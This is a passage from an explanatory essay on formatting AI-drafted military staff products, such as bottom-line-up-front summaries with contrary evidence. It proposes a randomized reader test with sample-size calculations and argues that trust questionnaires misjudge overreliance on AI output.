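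A brigade should adapt this advice with care, because Hughes and colleagues excluded tactical and operational decisions and didn't compare layouts. Their layers also separate the assessment from details of the AI system, whereas the 40-tonne limit is a fact about the bridge. If a staff put that limit in an annex, the top layer would be no safer than the capped version above.

The Butler Review, the 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on Iraqi weapons, supports keeping the limits of the evidence in the main text. It found that several key judgements in official prewar assessments didn't properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. A busy minister who read only those judgements would have been more certain than the evidence allowed.

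### Matching the format to the use

A staff can choose a format by asking how long the reader has, how much harm an error could do and whether the reader can check the source before acting. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the US standard for analytic products, allows this because it tells analysts to apply its principles to suit each product's purpose, sources and production timeline. The table gives one reasonable way to match formats to products.

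| Use | Time to read | Cost of an error | Can the reader check first? | Suggested format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent report | Seconds | Often high | Seldom | Fixed fields, with the original message underneath |
| Routine summary | A minute or two | Usually low | Yes, if the source is one click away | Capped BLUF, with the strongest contrary evidence and its source |
| Recommendation that commits forces | Half an hour or more | Very high, and hard to reverse | Yes, through the section chiefs | Evidence for every option, with a short BLUF cover if the commander wants one |

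**Urgent reports** leave no time for a balanced argument. If a patrol radios that it has seen three vehicles at a crossroads, the watch officer needs the number and the place. The best safeguard is to print the patrol's own words under the model's version, because the officer can read a 30-word message in about eight seconds and see whether the model changed "three" to "thirty".

Sometimes a document should not be machine-drafted at all. Semper Admin's online guide, *Practical AI Use for Marines*, advises using conventional methods when a task is high-stakes and urgent and nobody can verify the output. One risk of automating staff work, according to *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026), is that people under high stress may surrender to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A crew that can fill in six fields by hand in a minute gains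 little from a machine draft it has no time to check.

With **routine summaries**, small delays add up. The contrary-evidence version of the bridge summary is 24 words longer than the capped version, which adds six seconds of reading. An officer who reads 40 such summaries a day would spend four extra minutes on them. That is worth the time if it prevents even one serious error a month, provided the contrary-evidence line contains a specific objection.

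**Recommendations that commit forces** justify the most work, and the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues supports showing the evidence for every option. For Bridge 7, the options might be to cross there, use the crossing 18 kilometres south or wait for military bridging. A page that set out the evidence for each would put the 40-tonne limit beside the first option, and the commander would see what the other two would require before dismissing them. The operations officer could also write down her own choice before opening the machine's recommendation.

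### Should BLUF apply everywhere?

One argument for a single rule is that officers already know where to find the main point, and Suchan found that an unfamiliar layout can distract readers. Someone would also have to decide, often late at night, which documents qualify for exceptions. Canter warns that staffs become poorly coordinated when teams automate at different rates, and a headquarters with four competing templates could have a similar problem.

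Supporters of BLUF can also argue that little direct evidence supports moving the conclusion to the end, and that doing so might even increase the conclusion's influence. BLUF, by contrast, is certain to save time for every reader of a correct draft.

The argument for exceptions rests on the few documents in which an error could kill people. A commander about to send tanks over a bridge doesn't need to save 17 seconds, and she has staff who can check the evidence. The reader of an urgent report may have no such staff. Exceptions would not be new to the Army, whose 2014 running estimate ended with the recommendation.

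A general BLUF rule that also requires a line of contrary evidence addresses most of both arguments. The conclusion stays where readers expect it, and a reader who stops after two sentences still sees the main objection. Comparisons of several courses of action deserve an exception, but there isn't enough evidence to justify one for ordinary memoranda.

### A test a headquarters could run

The simplest useful test crosses the position of the conclusion with the length of the draft. This gives four formats: conclusion first and long, conclusion first and short, conclusion last and long, and conclusion last and short. The staff could run it as follows:

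1. Choose 20 products from old exercises for which the right answer is known, and write a correct and an incorrect draft of each.
2. Put every draft into all four formats. Keep the wording of the conclusion the same, along with the facts that could prove it wrong.
3. Assign each reader to one format at random. Give her ten correct drafts and ten incorrect ones, each about a different product, and vary which products are incorrect from reader to reader.
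4. Supply the source documents, set a realistic deadline and ask her to accept each draft or send it back.
5. Record each decision, whether she opened the source, how long she took and how confident she was.

Varying the incorrect products keeps one easy error from deciding the result, as it may have done in Friedman and colleagues' study. Because the short and long versions both contain the key facts, this test measures the effect of padding. A second test could use drafts the model shortened itself, to measure how often a length cap removes a key fact.

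The test includes a deadline because readers with unlimited time would probably check more sources than they do at work. The Fort Polk officers wrote in their Modern War Institute article that a staff with a structured draft and a deadline behaves very differently from one facing empty paragraphs.

The errors should vary too. Some drafts could misreport a number, others drop a qualification, and others draw the wrong conclusion from accurate facts. If every error were a mismatch between the first line and the last, evidence-first drafts would look better than they are. The staff should use fictional place names and mark every page as exercise material, so that a false bridge limit can't end up in a real plan.

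If half the drafts are wrong, readers may become more suspicious than they would be at work. A staff with more time could mix the 10 incorrect drafts with 30 correct ones. At three minutes a draft, that would take each reader two hours instead of one.

### How many readers it takes

Suppose readers accept 70 per cent of incorrect drafts in the present format, and the headquarters wants to know whether another format cuts this to 55 per cent. By convention, researchers choose a sample large enough to detect a real fall of that size 80 per cent of the time (80 per cent power), while accepting a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when none exists. The number of independent judgments for each format is then roughly

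(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45] / (0.70 − 0.55)² ≈ 160.

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk, and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The square brackets contain the natural variation in yes-or-no answers at the two rates, and the denominator is the square of the fall the headquarters hopes to detect. Halving that fall therefore roughly quadruples the sample needed.

Ten judgments by one officer are not independent, because a trusting reader will tend to accept most of them. If answers from the same reader correlate at 0.1, the sample has to grow by a factor of

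1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9.

That makes about 304 judgments, or 31 readers who each judge ten incorrect drafts. The ten correct drafts each reader sees don't count towards this total.

The correlation is a guess until the headquarters has run a pilot, and it matters a great deal.

| Fall in wrong acceptances | Independent judgments per format | Readers per format, correlation 0.1 | Readers per format, correlation 0.3 |
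|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 50% | 90 | 18 | 34 |
| 70% to 55% | 160 | 31 | 60 |
| 70% to 60% | 353 | 68 | 131 |

Crossing position with length lets the headquarters test the effects of both with the same 62 readers. When they are spread over the four formats, 31 see the conclusion first and 31 see it last, while 31 see a long draft and 31 a short one. Comparing two individual formats, such as long BLUF with short BLUF, takes 31 readers for each, or 124 for all four. To learn whether a length cap changes the effect of position by 15 points, the headquarters would need about four times the original 62 readers.

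Few brigades can spare that many officers. A smaller staff could test only two formats and show each reader five incorrect drafts in each. Each reader's results in one format can then be compared with her results in the other, and about 29 people would be enough if they are as trusting with one format as with the other. But a reader who has seen a line of contrary evidence in one draft may look for it in the next, which would make the two formats seem more alike than they are.

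A test of this size could also miss a harmful side effect. Suppose the new format lowers acceptance of correct drafts from 85 to 80 per cent. Detecting that fall reliably would take about 900 independent judgments per format. Yet if nine drafts in ten are correct, then for every 100 drafts, readers would reject 4.5 more correct ones, while the 15-point fall in wrong acceptances would mean they accept 1.5 fewer wrong ones. By the break-even reasoning used for length caps, the new format would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong draft did more than three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. A headquarters that finds no clear change in the acceptance of correct drafts should therefore report the range of losses it can't rule out.

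### Why a trust questionnaire isn't enough

Trust ratings could easily mislead a unit, though handing out the new format for a month and asking officers how far they trust it would take much less work than a test. Suppose two formats both earn an average trust rating of 5 out of 7. Readers accept 90 per cent of correct drafts in either format, but they accept 70 per cent of wrong drafts in the first and only 40 per cent in the second. The second format is far safer, but the ratings would not show the difference.

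One reason is that such questions are about the tool in general. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) measures agreement with statements such as "I can depend on the AI." An officer might reasonably agree because the model is usually right, yet not know that its summary of Bridge 7 is wrong.

Trust is also only one influence on reliance. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, lists workload, time limits, perceived risk and self-confidence among the others. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that someone may trust a system highly simply because it agrees with her, without having assessed its advice.

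The trust questionnaires themselves have problems. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Brühlmann and colleagues, 2024) tested the most commonly used one on 1,485 people, who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work. The questionnaire's designers had treated trust as a single scale, but the answers fitted two separate scales, one for trust and one for distrust, so a single average can hide a change in either. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) bases its trust score on eight statements, one of which is that the decision aid "works very quickly". A length cap could raise a score like that just by saving time.

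Ratings may even favour the worse format, as they tended to in the research on cognitive forcing. A draft that puts the 40-tonne limit directly under its conclusion shows the reader that the model has made a mistake, and she may well trust the tool less afterwards. A headquarters that picked the format with the highest rating would then drop the one that had helped its staff catch the error before tanks were lost in the river.

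Self-reports also depend on who answers. According to the War on the Rocks article, students in the Marine Corps staff-college trial who still used the planning tool in the later stages reported better answers. Persistence may have improved their results, as the authors suggest, but students who were getting poor answers may also have stopped using the tool.

Questions about checking have the same weakness. The 2022 survey lets people say they looked at the AI's suggestion and then verified it, and an officer who only glanced at the source list might honestly choose that answer. A log of which documents she opened is more reliable. The most useful question is how confident she is in each draft, asked before she learns whether it was right. The headquarters can use those answers to calculate calibration and AUC for each format, and so distinguish better judgment from general doubt.
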